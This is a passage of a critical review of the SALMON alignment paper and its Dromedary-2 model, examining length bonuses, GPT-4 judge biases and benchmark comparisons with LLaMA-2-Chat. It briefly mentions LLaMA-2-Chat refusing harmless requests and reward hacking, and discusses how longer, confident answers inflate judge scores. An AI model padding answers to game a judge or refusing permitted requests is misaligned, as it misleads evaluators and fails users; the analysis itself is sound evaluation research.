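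It also does not say how Sun and colleagues chose the checkpoint that became Dromedary-2, or what "best" refers to. If they chose it using the same benchmarks they reported results on, the reported scores will be somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Choosing the checkpoint with a separate set of prompts would have avoided this.

### Bonuses for language and length

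Weaker assistants sometimes answer in English when the prompt is in another language. The language bonus discourages this by giving extra reward when an automatic language detector finds that the prompt and response are in the same language. This is more dependable than relying on the Multilingual principle, which is absent from most draws. However, the right answer to an English request for a French sentence is in French, so it would not earn the bonus if the rule only compares languages. The paper describes no exception for such translation prompts.

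The length bonus is more questionable. Its coefficient $c$ is 5.0 for general questions and −2.0 for reasoning questions, such as those from MATH and from collections of problems with step-by-step solutions. A response of the maximum 1,024 tokens to a general question earns 5 points more than an empty one. For two responses that differ by 256 tokens,

$$5.0 \times \frac{256}{1024} = 1.25, \qquad e^{1.25} \approx 3.5.$$

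On the Bradley-Terry scale, an extra 256 tokens alone give the longer response odds of about 3.5 to 1. The longer response still gets the higher reward if the reward model assigns a 75% probability to the shorter one being better. On a reasoning question, the same 256 tokens lower the reward by 0.5, which gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the shorter response.

How much this matters depends on the typical gap between the reward model's scores for two responses, which the paper does not report. The reward model's 72% accuracy on Anthropic's Helpful set allows a rough estimate. If its confidence matched its accuracy, the typical gap would be a little under one point, and fewer than 200 extra tokens would cancel it.

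The KL penalty is too weak to limit response length. Suppose the starting policy would end its response at a given point with 99% probability, and the trained policy nearly always continues. Continuing is now about 100 times as likely, so the penalty is $0.02 \times \log 100$, or 0.09 points. The length bonus offsets this in 19 tokens. After that, each additional token adds a bonus of about 0.005 points, which exceeds its KL penalty as long as the trained policy makes tokens, on average, no more than about 1.3 times as likely as the starting policy did.

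Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the bonus. The first is that their supervised judge "occasionally struggles" to identify the more helpful response. The second is that users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer responses, which often examine a question more fully. The bonus deliberately builds in the preference for length that ordinary reward models pick up by accident, but it does not help the judge recognize a helpful answer. The bonus may also have raised the scores that GPT-4 later gave Dromedary-2.

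In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took length out of the reward instead. They trained a reward model with a separate output for length and discarded that output during reinforcement learning. This eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and they report a significantly better policy. Their preference data and models differed from SALMON's, so the result does not prove that SALMON would have done better without its length bonus. Sun and colleagues report no run without the bonus, so it is unknown how much of Dromedary-2's improvement came from the principles and how much from the five points added for length.

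The negative coefficient for reasoning has its own flaw, because it penalizes a long correct solution as much as a long wrong one, and a short wrong answer avoids most of the penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a later paper on the same problem, rescales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, to make models concise without weakening their ability to solve tasks.

### Before and after

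Sun and colleagues show four pairs of answers from before and after reinforcement learning and call them cherry-picked. The prompts come from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants.

The starting policy answers a question about what superposition is and how it relates to quantum entanglement in two paragraphs totaling about 110 words. The trained policy's answer is about 290 words long, with an enthusiastic opening, four numbered headings and a summary. This form is close to what the Vivid and Analytical Structure principles prescribe, and the extra words earn a length bonus of roughly 1.2 points, but they add little to the answer. One heading covers applications, which the question did not mention, and the section on the relationship omits the effect of measurement, which the shorter answer explained. Training similarly changes an answer on economic indicators, removing an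 opening disclaimer about being an AI language model and adding definitions of GDP, inflation and unemployment.

The mathematics sample shows a real improvement. The problem is to find the remainder when twice a number is divided by 4, given that the number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. Both answers correctly write the doubled number as $20x + 8$. The starting policy then gives the remainder as 8, which is impossible when dividing by 4, while the trained policy correctly gets 0. One selected problem cannot show how often training corrected such mistakes or introduced new ones.

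In the remaining sample, the user asks the assistant to speak like Elon Musk and explain why people need to go to Mars. The starting policy replies that it cannot fully imitate a real person and lists four general reasons. The trained policy accepts the role and writes in the first person, but still gives its reasons as five numbered points and a summary.

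## Comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat on chat tests judged by GPT-4

Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same 70-billion-parameter base model and trained on human preferences. Four selected answers cannot show which is the better assistant, so the researchers used three public tests of chat ability, all judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Dromedary-2 scored higher than LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench and lower on AlpacaEval.

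### How the tests work

| Test | Prompts | Turns | What GPT-4 does | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 2 | Scores each response from 1 to 10 | None |
| Vicuna-Bench | 80 | 1 | Compares two responses | Any model the researcher picks |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1 | Compares two responses | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer. For example, the question about economic indicators that Sun and colleagues used as a sample is followed by a request to explain everything again as if to a five-year-old. A model's result is the average of its 160 scores.

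Vicuna-Bench is older and simpler than MT-Bench. LMSYS introduced it in *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a chatbot trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, and described its GPT-4 judging there as "fun and non-scientific". Sun and colleagues chart their Vicuna-Bench result beside the MT-Bench scores and state in a caption covering both tests that Dromedary-2 outperforms LLaMA-2-Chat.

AlpacaEval scores a model by its win rate, the percentage of the 805 prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the model's response to text-davinci-003's. The prompts cover many topics but, according to *Zephyr* (2023), a paper on another chat assistant, they focus mostly on helpfulness.

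### Where the MT-Bench lead came from

| Model | Overall | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 8.08 | 7.81 |
| Dromedary-2 | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 |
| Vicuna-33b | 7.13 | 7.46 | 6.79 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 |

Dromedary-2 leads LLaMA-2-Chat by 0.49 points. The supervised model that Sun and colleagues started from was already ahead by 0.03, and reinforcement learning added the other 0.46. The two turns give a more complicated picture:

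| | Overall | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead before reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gain from reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Final lead | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model was clearly better than LLaMA-2-Chat at opening questions and clearly worse at follow-ups, and the two differences almost canceled. Its training prompts were all first messages, so one would expect it to be weaker at follow-ups. Open models of the time often had this problem. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*, the post that introduced MT-Bench scores to the public leaderboard, open models' scores dropped markedly from the first turn to the second, while those of the strong proprietary models held steady.

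Reinforcement learning also used no follow-up questions, so it is more surprising that it raised the second-turn score by twice as much as the first-turn score. The second-turn score had more room to rise, and a model that has learned to write fuller answers will presumably write them in both turns. Dromedary-2's score still drops by 0.81 points between the turns, compared with only 0.31 for LLaMA-2-Chat. MT-Bench has no third turn, so it is unknown whether Dromedary-2 would keep any of its lead in a longer conversation.

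A lead of 0.49 amounts to about 78 points spread over 160 scores. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. Suppose that the gap between the two models' scores on a question, averaged over both turns, has a standard deviation of 2 points. Across 80 questions the standard error is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.22,$$

and the lead is a little over two standard errors. On that assumption it is probably not just luck in the questions, though it would be weaker evidence if Sun and colleagues had picked the final checkpoint by its MT-Bench score. The lead of 0.03 before reinforcement learning is far too small to mean anything, so the supervised model and LLaMA-2-Chat were level overall. That is a good result for Self-Align, which had used no preference data of any kind.

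The baseline figure looks sound. A copy of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard from early August, on Hugging Face (2023), lists LLaMA-2-Chat at 6.86, close to the 6.88 that Sun and colleagues report. The same table helps show how far small MT-Bench differences can be trusted, because it also lists Elo ratings based on people's votes between anonymous models. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 on MT-Bench and Claude-1 scored 7.90, but voters put Claude-1 well ahead, with a rating of 1166 against 1122. Claude-2 beat Claude-1 by 0.16 on MT-Bench but had a rating 31 points lower. Dromedary-2's lead is larger than either of these MT-Bench differences, so the examples do not overturn it, but they involve the same kind of judgement between models of similar quality.

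### The AlpacaEval result

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates against text-davinci-003 of 92.66% for LLaMA-2-Chat and 88.32% for Dromedary-2. Because both rates are high, the prompts each model failed to win are more informative. Dromedary-2 failed to win about 94 of the 805 prompts, 60% more than LLaMA-2-Chat, which failed to win about 59.

The difference of 4.34 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the two win rates are treated as independent, so it is about three standard errors from zero. AlpacaEval has ten times as many prompts as MT-Bench, so the statistical evidence for LLaMA-2-Chat's lead on AlpacaEval is stronger than the evidence for Dromedary-2's lead on MT-Bench.

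The number of turns cannot explain why Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench but lost to it on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has only one turn, and Dromedary-2 did best on the first turn of MT-Bench. If only the number of turns mattered, Dromedary-2 should have won on AlpacaEval by more than its overall MT-Bench lead would suggest.

A difference in questions is a more plausible explanation. Reasoning, mathematics and coding make up 30 of the 80 MT-Bench questions, and Sun and colleagues had tailored parts of the reinforcement learning run to mathematics and reasoning. AlpacaEval's prompts resemble what people typed into a public chatbot demonstration. Dromedary-2 could therefore be better at hard problems and worse at everyday requests. Scores for each MT-Bench category would show whether this is true, but the paper does not include them.

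The scoring methods also matter, because excellent answers raise an MT-Bench score, whereas a win rate against a weak opponent depends mostly on avoiding bad ones. If one assistant scores 7 on every question and another scores 9 on four questions out of five and 3 on the fifth, the second has the higher average, 7.8. But against an opponent that always scores 5, the first wins every time and the second wins only 80% of the time. Dromedary-2 may resemble the second assistant. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes states unverified information as fact and makes reasoning errors, though they do not report whether it does so more often than LLaMA-2-Chat.

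AlpacaEval also seems to overrate LLaMA-2-Chat. The model's win rate there is higher than ChatGPT's 89.37% and Claude 2's 91.36%, even though both score at least a full point higher on MT-Bench. Few people who used all three in 2023 would have ranked LLaMA-2-Chat first, so the AlpacaEval result should not simply replace the MT-Bench one.

Still, the paper's summary of these results is too favorable. In the abstract, Sun and colleagues write that Dromedary-2 "significantly surpasses" several leading systems, including LLaMA-2-Chat, on various benchmarks. They repeat the claim in the conclusion and include chatbot benchmarks in it. But of the two chat comparisons with LLaMA-2-Chat that they report numerically, Dromedary-2 won one and lost the other. They mention AlpacaEval in the main text but give the result only in the appendix, where they write that Dromedary-2 "slightly" underperforms.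 They report no significance test for either comparison. It would be fairer to say that GPT-4 rated the two assistants about equally good at chat, with the order depending on the test. That would still be impressive, given how little new human labeling Dromedary-2 needed.

### How far GPT-4 can be trusted between two close models

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge against 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of MT-Bench answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4's scores matched a human judge's choice of winner in 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. This is the main evidence for using GPT-4 in place of human judges, and it is good evidence when one model is much better than another.

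But agreement fell to about 70% for the most closely matched models. Zheng and colleagues also warn that scoring answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would catch. For two assistants as close as these, GPT-4 and a person might well disagree on three pairs out of ten. Random disagreements would mostly cancel over many questions, but not if GPT-4 consistently favored something that one assistant did more than the other.

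Two known biases in GPT-4's judgments hardly matter here. GPT-4 tends to favor the answer it reads first, but MT-Bench has it grade one answer at a time, and AlpacaEval randomizes the order. GPT-4 may also favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that it gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though they had too little data to be sure of the cause. Sun and colleagues classify both Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat as trained without supervision from a stronger assistant, so their training should not have made either sound much like GPT-4.

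GPT-4's judgments are more of a concern in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Showing GPT-4 a reference solution cut the failures to three. SALMON's reward model had no reference solutions either, so it and GPT-4 could both have favored the same tidy but wrong derivations.

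### Long answers, lists and a confident tone

A bias toward long answers is the one most likely to affect Dromedary-2's score, because the model's training included a bonus of up to five points for length. If GPT-4 scores long answers with numbered headings higher regardless of their content, part of the 0.46-point gain comes from format.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time (two of 23 cases), so GPT-4 is good at spotting plain repetition. The test is less relevant to what Dromedary-2 adds, such as an unrequested section on applications or a closing summary, because that text is new, though not necessarily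 useful.

Answer length correlates strongly with winning in MT-Bench's data. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analyzing such evaluations, reports this correlation for both human judges and GPT-4. However, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude usually wrote the longer answers and were also the better models, so the correlation alone does not prove a bias.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence because it kept the model fixed and changed only the length. It compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those the model wrote when told to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%, so changing one sentence in the prompt multiplied the odds of winning by about six. Some of the concise answers may really have been worse, but the same model wrote all the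 answers, so a difference in knowledge or ability cannot explain the result.

Dubois and colleagues then corrected for length with a regression. For model $m$ and instruction $x$, they estimate the probability of beating the baseline as

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi_m \gamma_x\right),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's general quality, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The function tanh flattens out, so each additional word counts for less as the difference grows. After fitting the coefficients, they set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

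With this correction, the win rate in their experiment ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the model ranking and the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters may favor long answers too, so the improvement suggests that length raises GPT-4 Turbo's ratings more than theirs. The open models that lost the most places were trained with RLHF, as LLaMA-2-Chat was, which fits the suspicion that AlpacaEval overrates it. Length may therefore have helped both of the assistants that Sun and colleagues compared, and the published scores don't show which it helped more.

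In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo also gave longer arguments higher ratings, even when the shorter ones were more truthful. The debating models had been told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Tülu 2, described in Ai2's *Camels in a Changing Climate*, is perhaps the closest parallel to SALMON. It also starts from LLaMA-2, but its developers trained it directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its AlpacaEval score improved considerably, and its answers grew longer. Tülu 2's training had no explicit length bonus like SALMON's, so Dromedary-2's answers might have grown longer even without it.

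Newer studies suggest that the bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how strongly several models prefer an expanded answer to a shorter one. Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama favored the longer answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly favored the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. GPT-4o is a later model than the GPT-4 that judged Dromedary-2, so its score does not show that the 2023 results were free of length bias. Anyone with the two assistants' answers could check those results by scoring the answers again with a judge that has little preference for length.

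Tone may also affect the scores. A survey table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident, authoritative answers, even wrong ones, among the documented faults of model judges. The Vivid principle may have pushed Dromedary-2 towards such a tone. A model's MT-Bench score can rise sharply with hardly any gain in knowledge. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 good conversations, its score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Much of that improvement came from learning to answer like an assistant at all, which Dromedary-2 could already do before reinforcement learning.

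*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) points out that length also has a legitimate influence on quality, and that earlier attempts to remove length bias from reward models made them less accurate by ignoring this. In *Judging the Judges*, every judge correctly preferred a complete answer to one cut short in at least 88% of cases. The definitions that reinforcement learning added to the economics answer are probably useful to many readers. Some of the 0.46 points surely reflects better answers, but we can't work out how much from the published results.

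### The missing controls

The simplest control would have been to report the average length of each assistant's answers. Sun and colleagues had the answers, so they could easily have counted the words. Length could not explain the difference between Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat if their answers were equally long, but Dromedary-2's MT-Bench lead would be hard to trust if it wrote much longer ones.

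The length correction for AlpacaEval did not exist in 2023, but researchers later adopted it widely. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), for example, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. The correction might not work well for Dromedary-2. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model to separate the effects of length and quality. If a length bonus made nearly all of Dromedary-2's answers longer than the baseline's, there would be few short answers to use. The paper suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers in such cases, which would be easy to do.

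The most useful controls for evaluating SALMON as a method would be a run without the length bonus, which would show how much of the 0.46 points came from the principles, and a run with the bonus but no principles. The paper includes neither. It reports that further training with SALMON raised LLaMA-2-Chat's MT-Bench score by only 0.07, so the size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on the starting model.

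The paper also reports no repeated runs. Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce models of different quality, because chance affects the order of the prompts, the responses the policy samples and, in SALMON, the principles drawn for each prompt. Without at least a second run, readers cannot tell whether 7.37 is typical of the method or a lucky result. Repeating a run with a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive, so this omission is easier to excuse than the absence of word counts.

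Finally, no human evaluators compared the two assistants. Sun and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but say that it "is not always scalable and reproducible", and they leave it to future work. That is a good reason not to have people check every version of a model during development, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the final comparison. When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a win rate from $n$ independent votes is $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. With 400 votes it is 2.5 points, enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. Twenty people judging 20 pairs each could supply those votes, and Zheng and colleagues had collected about 3,000 from their 58 judges. Human evaluation is particularly important here because the paper's central claim is that a model's judgements can replace people's in training. Testing that claim with another model's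 judgements leaves open the possibility that the two models share preferences that people do not.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Dromedary-2, with either human or model judges. The weights have been public since October 2023, but few people seem to have tried them. A later Hugging Face listing showed three downloads for the finished adapter and four for an earlier version.

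## Comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat on reasoning, code, languages and truthfulness

The chat comparisons depended on GPT-4's preferences. Sun and colleagues also tested Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat on tasks with known correct answers, following the protocol from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a study of training data for open assistants. Dromedary-2 scored higher on every task. But several of its leads look less impressive next to the LLaMA-2 base model's scores, which the SALMON paper also reports.

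### The tests and the scores

Big-Bench Hard has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The model gets three worked examples and then answers a new question, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, in which the model completes a Python function from its description. The score is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. TydiQA tests question answering in 11 very different languages. The model gets a question and a passage that contains the answer, and its score depends on how many words its answer shares with the reference answer.

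| Test | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | LLaMA-2 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard, direct | 51.4 | 43.1 | 53.1 |
| Big-Bench Hard, step by step | 66.3 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval | 40.6 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| TydiQA | 64.3 | 27.9 | 63.5 |

### The base model as a control

Dromedary-2 could lead because its training improved on the base model, or because Meta's training left LLaMA-2-Chat with a lower score than the base model. Subtracting the base model's scores separates the two:

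| Test | Dromedary-2's lead | Dromedary-2's gain over base | LLaMA-2-Chat's loss from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard, direct | 8.3 | −1.7 | 10.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, step by step | 14.1 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | 5.6 | 9.1 | −3.5 |
| TydiQA | 36.4 | 0.8 | 35.6 |

On TydiQA and direct Big-Bench Hard, Dromedary-2 matches the base model or scores slightly below it, so its lead over LLaMA-2-Chat comes from LLaMA-2-Chat's low scores. On step-by-step Big-Bench Hard and HumanEval, Dromedary-2 also beats the base model. LLaMA-2-Chat's losses relative to the base model account for about three quarters of the four leads combined.

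A lower score does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. The same table includes results for OpenAI's models, which Sun and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues. GPT-4 scores 50.9 on direct Big-Bench Hard, slightly below the LLaMA-2 base model, although the figures may not be directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used only a sample of the questions. GPT-4 is still clearly the better reasoner, and it scores 88.0 when allowed to work step by step. On TydiQA, ChatGPT scores 51.9, more than 11 points below the base model. Both test formats seem to suit a base model, which simply continues a pattern of short answers.

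The paper gives no scores on these tests for Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how much of the result is due to SALMON and how much to the Self-Align stage before it.

### The gain in step-by-step reasoning

For a fair comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt as Dromedary-2. But the base model had no training with that prompt, which may have lowered its score. Other measurements suggest that it did:

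| Test and model | SALMON paper | Ai2 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard, step by step: base | 57.7 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Big-Bench Hard, step by step: LLaMA-2-Chat | 52.2 | 49.0 | – |
| HumanEval, first attempt: base | 31.5 | – | 29.9 |
| HumanEval, first attempt: LLaMA-2-Chat | 35.0 | – | 25.6 |
| TydiQA: base | 63.5 | 62.6 | – |
| TydiQA: LLaMA-2-Chat | 27.9 | 44.4 | – |

The middle column comes from Ai2, which tested both models while developing Tülu 2. *Llama 2* reports Meta's HumanEval score for the base model. Meta's other two figures are from its later model card for Llama 3, which AlphaNeural reproduces.

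Ai2 and Meta both reported scores for the base model on step-by-step Big-Bench Hard that were about 8 points higher than Sun and colleagues' and nearly equal to Dromedary-2's 66.3. Dromedary-2 therefore probably reasons about as well as the base model does with a suitable prompt. It still leads LLaMA-2-Chat, which Ai2 scored even lower than Sun and colleagues did.

Some of LLaMA-2-Chat's deficit may come from how the scoring script finds the answer. Under Wang and colleagues' protocol, the script takes the first word after "So the answer is". If that phrase is missing, it treats the whole response as the answer. A correct response that ends with "Therefore, option B is correct" would get no credit.

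The script for grade-school mathematics problems is more lenient because it takes the last number in the response, however the model words its conclusion. On that test, Ai2 measured LLaMA-2-Chat at 59.0 and the base model at 55.5. On the other step-by-step test, where the script was strict, LLaMA-2-Chat scored 17 points below the base model. The tests also differ in content, so this contrast is only suggestive, but a general loss of reasoning ability would not easily explain it.

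### The gain in code

HumanEval provides better evidence that Dromedary-2 improved on the base model. The score depends on whether the code works, so a pleasant style should not help, and the paper's figure for the base model is close to Meta's. The gain of 9.1 points is about 15 problems. Assuming the two scores are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is probably real. Dromedary-2's lead of 5.6 points over LLaMA-2-Chat is only about one standard error, but the lead would be much larger using Meta's own score for LLaMA-2-Chat.

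Training could produce this improvement in the first-attempt score just by making the base model more consistent, without adding programming knowledge. The base model solved 60.1% of the problems at least once when Ai2 gave it ten attempts at each, so it can evidently write many correct programs that it usually misses on the first try.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar gain, from 23.5 to 30.8, when they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ShareGPT conversations. Their training data included answers from ChatGPT and other assistants. Dromedary-2's gain is more notable because the model learned from answers that LLaMA-2 wrote itself.

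### Why LLaMA-2-Chat scored so low on TydiQA

Dromedary-2's largest lead over LLaMA-2-Chat, on TydiQA, is also its least reliable. Sun and colleagues followed the same published protocol as Ai2, and the two groups' scores for the base model differ by less than a point, but their scores for LLaMA-2-Chat differ by 16.5 points. Some detail of the prompt or the scoring must have had a large effect on that model, and Sun and colleagues do not report which prompt they gave it. In Ai2's results, LLaMA-2-Chat scores about 18 points below the base model, half the drop reported in the SALMON paper.

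Answer style could explain much of this loss. TydiQA's score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). Suppose the reference answer is two words long and the assistant replies with a correct sentence of 12 words that includes both. Precision is 2/12 and recall is 1, so

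$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{12} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{12} + 1} \approx 0.29.$$

An assistant could get every question right in full sentences and still score about as low as LLaMA-2-Chat did.

Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets separately. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 43.2 on TydiQA. The three datasets with the longest responses, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT, lowered the score to 33.4, 23.5 and 30.5 respectively. Wang and colleagues suspect that a lack of multilingual data caused such losses, but Open Assistant contains conversations in 35 languages and still lowered the score by almost 10 points. Alpaca, whose responses are short, also lowered the score, to 31.1, so length is not the whole explanation.

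LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta tested only in English before release, also tends to answer in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that, for prompts written in the language of the expected answer, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat kept to the right language with an average pass rate of 20.9% across six languages, compared with 99.3% for Llama 3.1. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in the small Llama 3 model, which mostly switched to English.

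An English answer to a Finnish question would share few words with the reference, apart from names and numbers. It would also fail the user, so any part of Dromedary-2's lead that came from answering in the right language would be a practical advantage. Dromedary-2's training included a bonus for replying in the language of the prompt.

Refusals are a less likely explanation. LLaMA-2-Chat sometimes refuses harmless requests, but if every refusal scored zero and its other answers were as good as the base model's, it would have to refuse 56% of the questions for its score to fall from 63.5 to 27.9. That refusal rate is implausible for factual questions whose answers are in the accompanying passage.

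Dromedary-2 may have kept the base model's TydiQA score partly because of QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, and not only because of its principles. Ai2 found that full fine-tuning lowered the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score from 62.6 to 53.6, while QLoRA on the same supervised data lowered it only to 60.9. Preference training can also lower the score much more than it did for Dromedary-2. When Ai2 trained the fully fine-tuned model further on preference comparisons, which were mostly in English, its score fell from 53.6 to 35.8.

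### Training prompts that resemble the tests

More than a quarter of Dromedary-2's supervised training prompts came from FLAN and T0. Many tasks in these collections have short, definite answers, like those in TydiQA and Big-Bench Hard. Training on such tasks seems to help a model keep to the expected format. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on human-written data that included FLAN, its TydiQA score rose from 56.8 to 58.3. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT alone lowered the score from 56.8 to 31.6.

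Sun and colleagues used only the prompts from these collections, so Dromedary-2 could not have memorized the reference answers while they trained it. But it could have learned when a short answer is appropriate, and the paper reports no check for overlap between the training prompts and the test questions.

The 7,500 MATH problems are a smaller concern because none of the reported tests is mainly about mathematics. At most, the problems gave the model practice in step-by-step reasoning, which could help on Big-Bench Hard. Wang and colleagues' protocol includes the grade-school mathematics test and MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, but Sun and colleagues report neither. The mathematics test would have shown whether the MATH problems achieved their purpose.

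### TruthfulQA and the remaining errors

TruthfulQA has about 800 questions that tend to elicit false answers based on common misconceptions. GPT-3, fine-tuned for this task, classifies each answer by whether it is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the share of answers that are both, so a model cannot score well by always declining to answer.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
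|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | – | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-2 base | – | 0.50 |

TruthfulQA is the only test in the group that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The gain of 9 points is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. False answers fell from 11% to 2%, while true but uninformative answers stayed at 14%, so the gain did not come from evasion. Two of the principles used in reinforcement learning, "Honest and Accurate" and "Candor", directly reward the behavior that TruthfulQA measures, so the gain is a good sign that the principles had their intended effect.

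The comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat is weaker. Sun and colleagues took its score of 0.64 from Meta's paper and warn that Meta's judge model may not exactly match theirs. Such differences can matter a good deal, since Meta scored the base model at 0.50, while Ai2, which also trained its own judges, scored the same model at 0.38. Dromedary-2 leads by 20 points, which is more than that gap, so it is probably more truthful on this test, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Sun and colleagues also call their result a new state of the art, although Vicuna-13b, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT conversations, has the same combined score in their table.

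TruthfulQA covers only one kind of error, the repetition of familiar myths. A model can learn to reject these and still invent a date or a citation when asked about something obscure. Sun and colleagues warn that Dromedary-2's unverified statements and reasoning errors could mislead users, but they do not measure how often either occurs. They suspect that the reward model's limitations partly cause these errors, and suggest connecting the reward model to fact-checking tools. Until someone measures these errors, the truthfulness score of 0.98 is a poor guide to how often Dromedary-2's answers to ordinary questions are true.

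## The human supervision behind the two models

Sun and colleagues report Dromedary-2's MT-Bench score alongside the number of human annotations used for each assistant. They list six demonstrations and no preference labels for Dromedary-2, against 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference labels for LLaMA-2-Chat. These figures are nearly correct if they cover only the data each team newly collected for its own model. But the count of zero preference labels excludes 320,000 existing human preferences that Dromedary-2's reward model also learned from.

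### What Meta's numbers count

For each of the 27,540 demonstrations, an annotator wrote both a prompt and its answer. One example in *Llama 2* is a request for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, followed by the poem. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at that point because it found that tens of thousands were enough. It had started supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data, which is not counted in the 27,540, but got better results when it set aside millions of third-party examples and used a smaller number of its own.

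For each of the 1,418,091 preference labels, an annotator wrote the prompt, chose the better response, and rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta trained the reward model to produce a wider gap in score where the annotator had seen a bigger difference. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta*, a newsletter post on the release, estimates that the preference data would cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 per comparison.

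Meta also trained its reward models on public preference datasets, which are not counted in the 1,418,091 comparisons. *Llama 2* lists about 1.5 million of these public comparisons, over a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The list also includes Anthropic's data and part of Stanford's SHP, the two datasets that SALMON uses. Meta first used the public data to get its reward models started while its annotators were still working. It kept the data in the mixture because it saw no harm and thought the data might help the models generalize and prevent reward hacking.

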